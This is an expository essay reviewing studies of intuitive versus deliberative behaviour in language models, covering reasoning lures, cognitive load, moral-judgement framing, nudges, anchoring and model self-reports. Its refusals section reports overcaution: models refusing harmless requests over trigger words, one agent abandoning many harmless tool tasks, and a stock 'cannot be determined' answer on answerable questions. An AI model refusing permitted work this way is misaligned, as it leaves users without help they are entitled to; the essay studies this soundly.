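In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems of three types. The first type resembles the bat-and-ball problem. In the second, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the model has to say how long two machines need to make two widgets. The intuitive answer is two minutes, but the correct answer is five. In the third, something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days,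 and the model has to say when the space was half full. The intuitive answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

| | Correct | Lure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 | 2 |

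ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers forbade this, it solved fewer problems and gave more lures, with no increase in other errors. That fits the prediction, but the effect was small, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without written reasoning as with it. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra removed most of its lures, but other errors replaced more than half of those removed, so fewer lures do not always mean better reasoning.

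Hagendorff and colleagues think the ChatGPT models had acquired good intuitions for these problems. To test whether a model could acquire such intuitions, they showed GPT-3 solved examples. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the machine problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the price problems after 30. A model can answer these problems correctly out of habit if it has learned a simple recipe for each type, which is repeating the number of minutes, subtracting one day, or subtracting one price from the other and halving the result.

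Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most errors by an earlier generation of models were not the ones a human bias would produce. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

### Switching between the lure and the right answer during training

A model can also switch between the two answers with no change in how much it may write. Wen, Wu and colleagues (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026) tested saved copies of two base models, OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B, from different points in training. They made 200 versions of each of three classic reflection problems by changing the objects and numbers, asked for only the numerical answer, and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the lure.

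The larger model repeatedly switched between favouring the lure and favouring the correct answer, mostly after much training. The smaller one mostly kept favouring the lure on the bat-and-ball and doubling problems. The switches can be abrupt. In a related test, OLMo3-32B saw sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then one that broke the pattern. It solved 81% of the pattern-breaking sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout training.

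Wen and colleagues describe the lure as System 1 thinking and the correct answer as System 2. However, the model had no room to write out its reasoning for either answer, and a rule such as "subtract and halve" would solve every version of the bat-and-ball problem. The test also cannot detect general confusion, because it compares only two answers. The results show that a model's preference for a lure can appear and disappear depending on the text it has recently trained on. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns and more general methods compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data can determine which prevails.

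### When one step has to do the work of two

Jev, a model that takes a list of options and returns a probability for each, answers without written reasoning. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it Hagendorff's 150 problems with four possible answers each. It chose the correct answer on 99% and the tempting wrong answer on 1%. The problems had been public for three years, but Jev also solved 96% of control versions in which the tempting answer was correct. A model that had only learned to avoid tempting answers would have failed those.

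The list of options makes the problems much easier. To check whether the ball costs 5 cents, a model only has to add $0.05 and $1.05. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Jev on games in which the best choice depends on what a rational opponent will do, which the input doesn't state.

In one game, action C pays 86, 85 or 62 points against the opponent's three moves, and action B pays 54, 2 or 83. The opponent's third move always pays the opponent most, and B is better against that move, but C's higher average makes it tempting. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79 and B 0.13. When the researchers told it which move the opponent would make, it gave B 0.96.

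Across 90 games with a lure of this kind, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing among three actions. But as predicted, it chose the lure more often than a guesser would. It did so in 53% to 71% of the games, depending on how many steps of reasoning the game required, compared with about a third for guessing. Also as predicted, it did well when the action with the highest average was the right one, choosing correctly 77% to 93% of the time.

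Telling Jev to reason about the opponent first barely helped, because Jev can't write anything down. Splitting the task did help. In a separate request, Jev predicted the opponent's move correctly 90% of the time. When the researchers put Jev's own prediction into a second request, its accuracy on the games with a lure rose from 33% to 94%. Jev could therefore predict the opponent's move and respond to a prediction, but it did not combine the two in a single step.

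### Giving the lure on purpose

More reasoning can also produce more lure answers. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as particular people, each described by age, personality and a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The lure is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

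Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode off, gave no lure answers, even when playing the least reflective people. Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning on, gave them about a third of the time on one of the two tests, about as often as the 471 people in the comparison group. Turning reasoning off removed most of the lure answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is the opposite of what the simple prediction implies.

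A plausible reason is that, to imitate a careless person, the model has to work out which mistake that person would make. A lure given as part of such an imitation is a deliberative response by the definition used here, because it depends on the goal in the prompt. The prediction therefore applies only when the model is trying to give the right answer.

### Adding a second task

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) adapted the cognitive load experiment for language models, using plausibility as the cue. Someone who reads "The cocktail blended the bartender" may take it to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, because that makes more sense. People make this mistake more often under load.

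Seven models read plausible and implausible sentences and answered yes-or-no questions about them under three conditions:

- **Single:** the sentence appears on its own.
- **Noisy:** pieces of arithmetic appear between the words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the ="), and the model should ignore them.
- **Dual:** the text is the same as in the noisy condition, but the model must also solve the sums.

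The noisy condition is the essential control because, without it, a worse result in the dual condition could come from the jumbled text rather than the second task.

For each condition, Emura and Sugawara subtracted accuracy on implausible sentences from accuracy on plausible ones, then compared these gaps:

gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

effect of the second task = gap in the dual condition − gap in the noisy condition

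They made the same comparison between the dual and single conditions. Comparing the two differences in accuracy keeps a general loss of accuracy from being mistaken for a stronger effect of plausibility. If the second task merely made a reader guess on 20% of the questions, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.92 would fall to about 0.86 and 0.84, and the gap between them would shrink slightly. A wider gap means errors have become more common where plausibility misleads.

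The human results show how the measure works:

| | Single | Noisy | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Implausible sentences | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gap (from unrounded figures) | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.064 |

The second task widened the gap by 0.064 − 0.035 = 0.029, which is in the expected direction but comes from only 14 people. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people and excluded 19 under the same accuracy rules they applied to the models. They considered the sample too small for a statistical test.

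GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini relied more on plausibility in the dual condition than in the other two, on four of six sentence types. The shift was large enough to matter only for GPT-4o, since the other two models still answered nearly every question correctly. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse on implausible sentences when the arithmetic was present, whether or not they had to solve it. For these four, the experiment gives no clear evidence that solving the arithmetic had an effect beyond that of the cluttered text.

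The kinds of mistakes made by the three models that did shift support the plausibility explanation. These models made the most errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which look sensible if a reader skips the small words. They also answered "yes" too often, but this can't explain the whole effect, because the gap also widened for questions whose correct answer was "yes".

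It is less certain that the second task used up a limited resource. Unlike the noisy prompt, the dual prompt included an instruction to prioritize the sums over the question about the sentence. Models in the dual condition also wrote out the sums before answering, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. Having models copy the sums without solving them, under the same priority instruction, would help separate these influences from the demands of the arithmetic.

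### Second tasks and shuffled statements

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) varied the presentation of problems more widely. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps the question and answer the same but changes what surrounds them. Some problems are arithmetic word problems. Others require the model to follow a chain of substances that turn into one another, or to work out a rule for changing a code and apply it to a new code. Most prompts also contain several problems that the model should ignore.

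The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The secondary tasks were to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, and multiply two numbers such as 34 and 26.

| | Arithmetic stories | Chains | Code rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 88.3 | 97.2 | 45.0 |
| Remember three words | 88.5 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
| Count a word | 82.2 | 94.8 | 40.8 |
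| Multiply | 85.1 | 94.3 | 38.6 |
| Statements in order | 89.5 | 97.9 | 49.7 |
| Shuffled within each problem | 76.3 | 95.4 | 29.0 |
| Shuffled across problems | 55.1 | 83.7 | 18.5 |

Adding a second task lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, while shuffling statements across problems lowered it by 14 to 34. The memory task is a doubtful imitation of the human one because the model can look back at the three words in the prompt, while a person has to remember them. That may be why the task had no effect on the arithmetic stories.

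Load also affected larger models on more realistic material. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models answer questions about contracts and scientific papers. Adding many irrelevant passages lowered the average score by 26.9 points on contracts and 22.0 on papers.

Gupta and colleagues scored only accuracy, so these figures don't show whether models fell back on a cue. The code problems could be used to test this. Accuracy on them fell from 52.3% to 21.0% when the surrounding problems looked similar to the target but followed a different rule. Counting the wrong answers that used the surrounding problems' rule would show how much of the drop came from copying and how much from confusion.

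Gupta and colleagues also tried to measure load separately from difficulty. For each model, they trained a small neural network to tell low-load from high-load versions of the same problem, using 30 measurements of the model's internal activity as it read the prompt. On new problems, the network's output, which they call the Extraneous Load Score, was higher for a shuffled prompt than for an ordered one of the same length 99.8% of the time.

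They then made the problems harder without changing the layout. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points on the arithmetic stories and 56.6 on the code rules, but the score changed by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, rising in one case and falling in the other. The score therefore depends much more on presentation than on difficulty.

The score may not measure a single quantity called load. When the researchers left one kind of change out of training, the score often failed to detect it, and it was close to chance when the omitted change was a second task. Average performance on omitted changes was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.85 after only four pairs of examples. The network may therefore have learned what each change looks like inside the model, rather than a load common to all of them.

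### When reasoning helps less against intuition

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) found that, on questions about the effects of real policies, adding reasoning helped less where intuition was wrong than where it was right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning worked by overriding a misleading first answer. Some questions had an obvious answer, such as whether wider public health insurance increases the use of health care. Others had an answer that went against common sense. For example, when daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could pay for.

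Four models answered 40 such questions ten times under each of five prompts. He measured the benefit of reasoning with odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 80% to odds of 4. On obvious cases, asking a model to think step by step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3. On counter-intuitive cases, that multiplier was only 0.278 times as large:

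17.3 × 0.278 ≈ 4.8

If a model would otherwise get a question right half the time, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 raises its accuracy to about 95%, and multiplying them by 4.8 raises it to about 83%. Reasoning helped with both kinds of question, though he calls this a paradox.

The regression behind these ratios mixes two question formats. Every obvious case used a three-option question about whether something would rise, fall or stay the same, while 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases used a yes-or-no question, which models nearly always got right anyway. In the harder three-option format alone, reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the 13 obvious cases and by 13.8 points, from 70.0% to 83.8%, on the eight counter-intuitive ones. The difference remains in this fairer comparison, but it depends on very few cases. The three annotators also agreed only modestly about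 which findings were counter-intuitive.

According to He, the first step of reasoning starts from the same intuition that causes the error, and later steps only partly correct it. The obvious cases raise a difficulty for this view, because models that answer from intuition when they don't reason should already get those cases right, leaving reasoning little to add. Yet averaged over all five prompts, accuracy in the harder format was about the same for obvious cases (68.2%) as for counter-intuitive ones (69%). Some models may have been too cautious to predict any effect until the prompt made them list the likely causes. When models were told to answer as an experienced econometrician, 65% of their errors were answers of "no significant change". Reasoning could correct that caution without overriding any intuition.

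Taking the most common of ten answers to each question raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models were mostly repeating the same mistakes. Accuracy on those cases also differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.2 at 94.5% and GPT-4.1 at 43.2%.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning. It found that models were generally more reliable on counter-intuitive probability problems with explicit reasoning than without it. Written reasoning may help more when the input contains the information the model needs. Probability problems can be worked out from the facts given, whereas nothing in the question about daycare fines determines how parents will react.

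### An opening word can decide whether a model checks its work

A model with plenty of room to reason may not use it well. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of larger DeepSeek models. The researchers chose the first word of the reasoning and let the model write the rest. After "Okay" or "Alright", the models usually wrote at length, checked their steps and sometimes backtracked. After words such as "To", they tended to work straight through to an answer. The opening word changed accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

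One model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses the digits 0 to 6. With no required first word, it began with "First", correctly worked out that 6 + 5 is 14 in base 7, then combined the digits wrongly and answered 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it added the numbers in two ways, compared the results and correctly answered 146.

Checking could also lead a model away from a correct answer. When an even smaller model was asked for the capital of Greece, it answered "Athens" if its reasoning began with "The". If the reasoning began with "Okay", the model mentioned Athens, doubted it over several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki.

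When the models chose their own opening, they mostly reasoned straight through the base-7 sums, where checking would have helped, and deliberated at length about capital cities, where deliberation did harm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained both styles of reasoning without explanations of why a question called for one or the other. A model trained on such data has to learn which style to use from whatever features happen to accompany each one. In a related experiment with equation puzzles, just reordering the equations could change which line of reasoning a model started on.

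A cue can therefore also determine whether a model deliberates. The evidence is strongest for the effect of the opening word, because the researchers set that word themselves. They showed less directly which features of a question lead a model to open with "Okay". A further test could pair sums that look alike but differ in whether they need carrying, such as 66 + 50 and 12 + 11 in base 7, and see whether the opening word changes with the need to check.

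## Do framing and instructions change a model's judgements and values?

Unlike sums in base 7, many questions used to study a model's character have no single right answer. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether a man should question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea when caffeine makes her anxious. Researchers can't mark a model's verdict on such a question right or wrong, but they can test what the verdict depends on. A deliberative verdict should stay the same after irrelevant rewording, respond to relevant reasons and change little after reflection. A recited verdict can also stay the same after rewording and reflection, so the response to reasons is the most informative of the three tests.

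*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' similar distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). A test that scores only the answers can't distinguish competence from a good imitation, which they call the facsimile problem.

### Retelling the same dilemma

The question about the tea comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 such posts and 11 rewritten versions of each. Some versions changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, and others changed the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person. The researchers also left some posts unchanged and varied only how they asked for the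 verdict. The table shows how often the verdict changed, in percent. Its first column shows how often three identical requests did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Same request repeated | Trivial edit | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
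| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 |

Trivial edits mostly changed verdicts no more than chance would, though GPT-4.1 is a possible exception. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, but a model's verdict might reasonably depend on who is telling the story, since people may leave things out when they describe their own quarrels. The versions with a changed point of view also dropped the forum's slang, which could itself have affected the verdicts.

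Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they varied. But the last two columns are not directly comparable with the others, because they come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. Content edits changed only 8.9% of them, compared with 54.0% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault. Many of the changes therefore happened in cases where a small consideration could reasonably change the verdict.

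Removing the request for a verdict had the clearest effect of any change in how models were asked. When models received only the post, the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. They mostly offered support and practical advice instead, so models that judge people harshly on this test may not do so in ordinary conversation.

Reasoning models were not clearly more stable. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. When the models rechecked a conclusion in their written reasoning, the verdict was more likely to change. But different models tended to recheck on the same posts, so the difficulty of those posts probably explains both the rechecking and the instability.

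An irrelevant story can also influence a judgement. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short texts about a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work before moral questions. The idea comes from experiments on people, some of which found that pleasant smells made them more helpful and unpleasant noise made them less helpful. In scenarios with a clearly better action, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30% on average. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% in the models tested. GPT-4.1's judgements of other people's behaviour hardly changed.

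Negation allows a stricter test because it changes a statement's meaning in an exact way. A model that agrees that someone should report a theft ought to disagree that they should not report it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses such minimal pairs and attributes any inconsistency to how the model handles the negation. A model that answers inconsistently may therefore have a stable view about theft but trouble with the word "not".

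Even a perfectly stable judgement may be a bad one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions, using the model's own ratings as the reward. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% after it. But the trained model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

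### Endorsements without reasons

To test responsiveness to reasons, researchers need to compare good reasons with bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, came close to this by telling nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. Sometimes the endorsed answer was the correct one and sometimes it wasn't. A model that never changes its answer is stubborn, and one that always does is gullible, so they compared two rates:

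A = wrong answers corrected after a helpful endorsement / right answers abandoned after a misleading one,

with each rate taken as a share of the answers that could have changed in that direction. On factual questions, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful from harmful pressure when the question is a moral one.

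The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before any endorsement, the models agreed with the answer key on only 50.3% of the two-option moral questions. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, its "right" and "wrong" answers are effectively two random halves of the test, and pressure to change should work equally well on both. We would then expect a ratio near 1 however the model weighs endorsements. The endorsements also gave no reasons, so the experiment shows how models react to social pressure, not whether they can recognise a good moral argument. Many moral answers were still easy to dislodge. Even when models gave their first answer a probability above 0.9, they abandoned 41.2% of the "right" moral answers, compared with 19.3% of the factual ones.

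### Nudges in an online shop

A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers people towards one of them without removing the others. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested nudges on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. The agents had to buy six groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products for each. In one condition, the shop had already selected one product. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The nudges favoured each product equally often, so an agent unaffected by them would choose the nudged product about half the time.

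Halimeh and colleagues expected reasoning to weaken the effect of the default, which relies on people not thinking about it, and to strengthen the effect of the label, which works only if someone takes in its information. They ran 3,600 shopping trips with large and small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning mode off and on.

In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) then ran a slightly adapted version on three models that choose from a list without generating text. One was Jev, the model that solved the reflection problems but had trouble with games that required two steps. The table shows how often, in percent, each kind of agent chose the nudged product.

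| Agent | No nudge | Preselected product | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, reasoning off | about 50 | 92 | 96 |
| Six language models, reasoning on | about 50 | 86 | 98 |
| Jev | 47–49 | 99.9 | 82 |
| Decision-1 | 47–49 | 97.5 | 75 |
| d1 | 47–49 | 99.4 | 96 |

Both predictions held on average. With reasoning on, the odds of keeping the default roughly halved, and the odds of following the label rose by a factor of 1.7. The effects varied widely between models. Reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance of the label from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time in both modes, so reasoning could not increase the effect.

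Kaltenpoth and colleagues see a System 1 pattern in the three models that generate no text, because the default affected them more than the label did. But the language models followed the label more than the default even with reasoning off, so the lack of written reasoning can't fully explain the pattern. The two studies also differed in their task text and in the software that connected the models to the shop.

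Following a nudge wasn't a mistake in either study. The user gave no criteria for choosing, customer satisfaction is some evidence of quality, and a shopper with no preference loses nothing by keeping the default. To find out whether a nudge can override a reason, researchers could have the user ask for the cheaper product, then nudge the agent towards the more expensive one. An agent that bought the more expensive product would be following the nudge instead of the user's request.

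### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models for this anchoring effect in two ways. In 60 questions, the model first had to decide whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. It then had to estimate the quantity. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

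anchor index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|.

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500, and the median estimates are 900 and 1,900. The index is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5, which means the estimates moved half as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

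The other 40 questions came after an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both kinds of question, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode to 60.5% for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share was 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, and 27.3% for GPT-4o.

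Most of the larger models anchored more on the fjord questions, but the number in those questions might be informative, since people rarely ask whether something exceeds a wildly implausible figure. The slot machine questions better test the effect of an irrelevant cue, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on only 5.0% of them. However, the measure for those questions counts any change in the estimate, even one away from the irrelevant number. A comparison with an unrelated sentence containing no number would show how much of the change was anchoring. Reasoning may explain the lower rates, but other differences between the models could also be responsible.

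### Opinions after reflection

When a question has no correct answer, it is less clear what reasoning should improve. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for their views on 20 topics, such as free speech, immigration and surrogacy. The models either answered directly, reasoned first, or reviewed their earlier reasoning and answered again. Each question was asked five times and had five options, on a scale such as strong agreement to strong disagreement, plus the option to refuse.

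For nine of the ten models, repeated answers agreed less after reflection than when the model answered directly. Llama 3.3 70B's reliability score, for example, fell from 0.99 to 0.93, where 1 means identical answers. DeepSeek 3's score stayed the same. If reflection helped models find a view they could stand by, their answers should have agreed more. Reflection had no consistent effect on how strong the opinions were. GPT-4o's average strength rose from 0.45 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongest), while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

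Answers to different questions on the same topic became more alike in nine of the ten models. This doesn't necessarily mean the models' outlooks became more coherent. The score measures how widely a model's average answers are spread, so a model that answered "neutral" to everything would get a perfect score. Less reliable answers can also raise the score, because averaging five conflicting answers gives a result near the middle.

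A change after reflection is hard to interpret because the request to reconsider may suggest that something was wrong with the first answer, and the models received no new facts. A better experiment would give the models a relevant fact after some answers and an irrelevant fact after others, then compare how often they change their opinions.

A model's stated values may also fail to match its choices in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the size of this mismatch in 24 models depended heavily on whether they could give a neutral answer. When models could express indifference while stating their values, those values predicted their forced choices in scenarios much better. Letting them answer "depends" in the scenarios as well reduced the correlation to about zero or below. Without a neutral option, a weak preference looks the same as a firm one, so some apparent contradictions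 may come from questions on which the model had hardly any preference.

### Rules, reasons and virtues

Developers also try to shape a model's conduct with written instructions. A bare rule might work as a cue, while a rule with a reason gives the model some idea of when it applies. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) compared four conditions: no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, and a virtue framing that described the model as capable of ethical reflection. In each simulation, ten copies of a model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to each other or write private monologues.

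The main measure was an index of how far private ethical thinking diverged from public behaviour. With Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, bare rules increased the divergence, and adding reasons reduced it. Fukui reports this as a replication of an earlier finding, but the Llama data came from that earlier study, so the result isn't independent confirmation. None of the 18 corresponding tests on GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the form of an instruction has the same effect across models.

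Its comparison of two models that were about equally consistent is more useful. In English, Llama scored 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.40 for applying the same values across dilemmas. But Claude's simulations contained 43.7 phrases such as "from her perspective" or "another option would be", compared with 9.2 for Llama. Fukui concludes that Llama repeated a formula and Claude applied principles. GPT-4o mini reproduced the wording of its instructions most closely and used the fewest of these phrases, so repeating a rule is evidently a poor sign that a model has thought about it.

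These phrase counts are exploratory, as Fukui acknowledges, and they partly measure how much a model writes. After adjusting for length, Qwen's English text contained at least as many of the phrases as Claude's. A model can also learn to write "from her perspective" as a routine phrase. To test whether a model uses the reason behind a rule, researchers could change the situation so that the reason no longer applies. For example, if a rule forbids sharing phone numbers because strangers might harass their owners, a model that uses the reason should still give out a public helpline's number.

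### Refusals and other stock answers

A model may refuse a request because of what it would lead to or because it contains a word that often appears in dangerous requests. Refusing a harmless request because of such a word is similar to over-applying a constraint, as in driving to the car wash only to buy a gift card.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that seemed to have no influence changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. Since the meaning stayed the same, this is good evidence that some refusals depended on the specific word used.

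They also added an alarming but unrelated word to the end of harmless requests that the models otherwise almost never refused. In one model, this raised the refusal rate by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. That result is more ambiguous because nearly all the refusals treated the extra word as part of the request, so the model may have misread what the user wanted.

Paired requests let us calculate selectivity for refusals. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gave models with access to tools 11 harmless tasks, such as paying an authorised invoice, and 11 harmful ones, such as paying a bribe. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out a harmful task in these pairs, so a test with harmful tasks alone would have given both a perfect score. But Gemini completed all 110 harmless attempts, while Claude completed 61. If we count every failure to act as a refusal, selectivity is 1 − 0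 = 1 for Gemini and 1 − 49/110 ≈ 0.55 for Claude. Claude's figure is only a rough estimate, because some of its 49 failures may have been ordinary mistakes and the paired tasks differed in more than the deciding fact.

Developers report much lower rates on their own tests, which mostly contain easier requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published evaluation, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 made this error more often in reasoning mode.

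A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of coding tests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the company's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports both a high rate of safe responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model.

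Some refusals don't come from the model. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card, separate programs called classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5.1 and will block some harmless ones. Researchers studying the model's own habits have to exclude these refusals.

"Cannot be determined" can become a stock answer in much the same way. It is correct when a question invites a stereotype without giving enough information, but not when the text contains the answer. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* points out that accuracy on the answerable questions in a standard bias test fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions of Claude. When Claude Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always answered "cannot be determined". Its bias scores stayed close to zero, so a test that measured only bias would have missed the problem.

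### What a model says about itself

A model's statements about its own nature are especially hard to test, because nobody has correct answers to check them against and developers train models on how to discuss the subject. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers. If so, the consistency of those answers is evidence about the training, not about any inner state. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists "excessive uncertainty about experiences" among its observations, which suggests that Anthropic also sees a risk of models giving stock disclaimers.

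The same assessment used evidence besides consistency. According to a summary of its welfare section, Mythos Preview's answers were less formulaic than those of earlier models and harder to sway with leading questions. The model's stated preferences also correlated with internal patterns that represent emotions. This correlation makes it less likely that the model was only reciting answers, although training could have shaped the patterns and the answers together.

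Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare* that Claude Opus 5 put the probability that its own interests matter morally at 41%. The estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after the model received a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents. Mowshowitz describes supplying these documents as "stacking the deck". The model was evidently not repeating a fixed number, but it may have either weighed relevant evidence or adopted the outlook of whatever it had just read. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the model an equally long set of documents supporting the opposite conclusion, and another set unrelated to the question.

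### When stability is a merit

It might seem unfair to treat an unchanging answer as a possible habit, since a stable answer can also come from deliberation. A person of good character doesn't reconsider cruelty whenever someone describes it in a new way, and a model that did so would be easy to manipulate. There can also be good reasons not to respond to an argument. Someone who has deliberately decided never to take bribes may refuse to discuss a clever case for taking one, because people who offer bribes have an interest in making the case sound convincing.

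This objection is right about rewording and pressure, so stability alone can't count as evidence of habit. But a model with a firm value still has to identify the cases that value covers. A model that is firmly against bribery should refuse to pay a bribe that the user calls a "consulting fee", and it should pay a real consulting fee even if the request contains the word "bribe", for instance because the consultant teaches staff to recognise bribes. A model that reacts to the word would get both cases wrong. The model can get both right without giving up its value or entertaining arguments against it.

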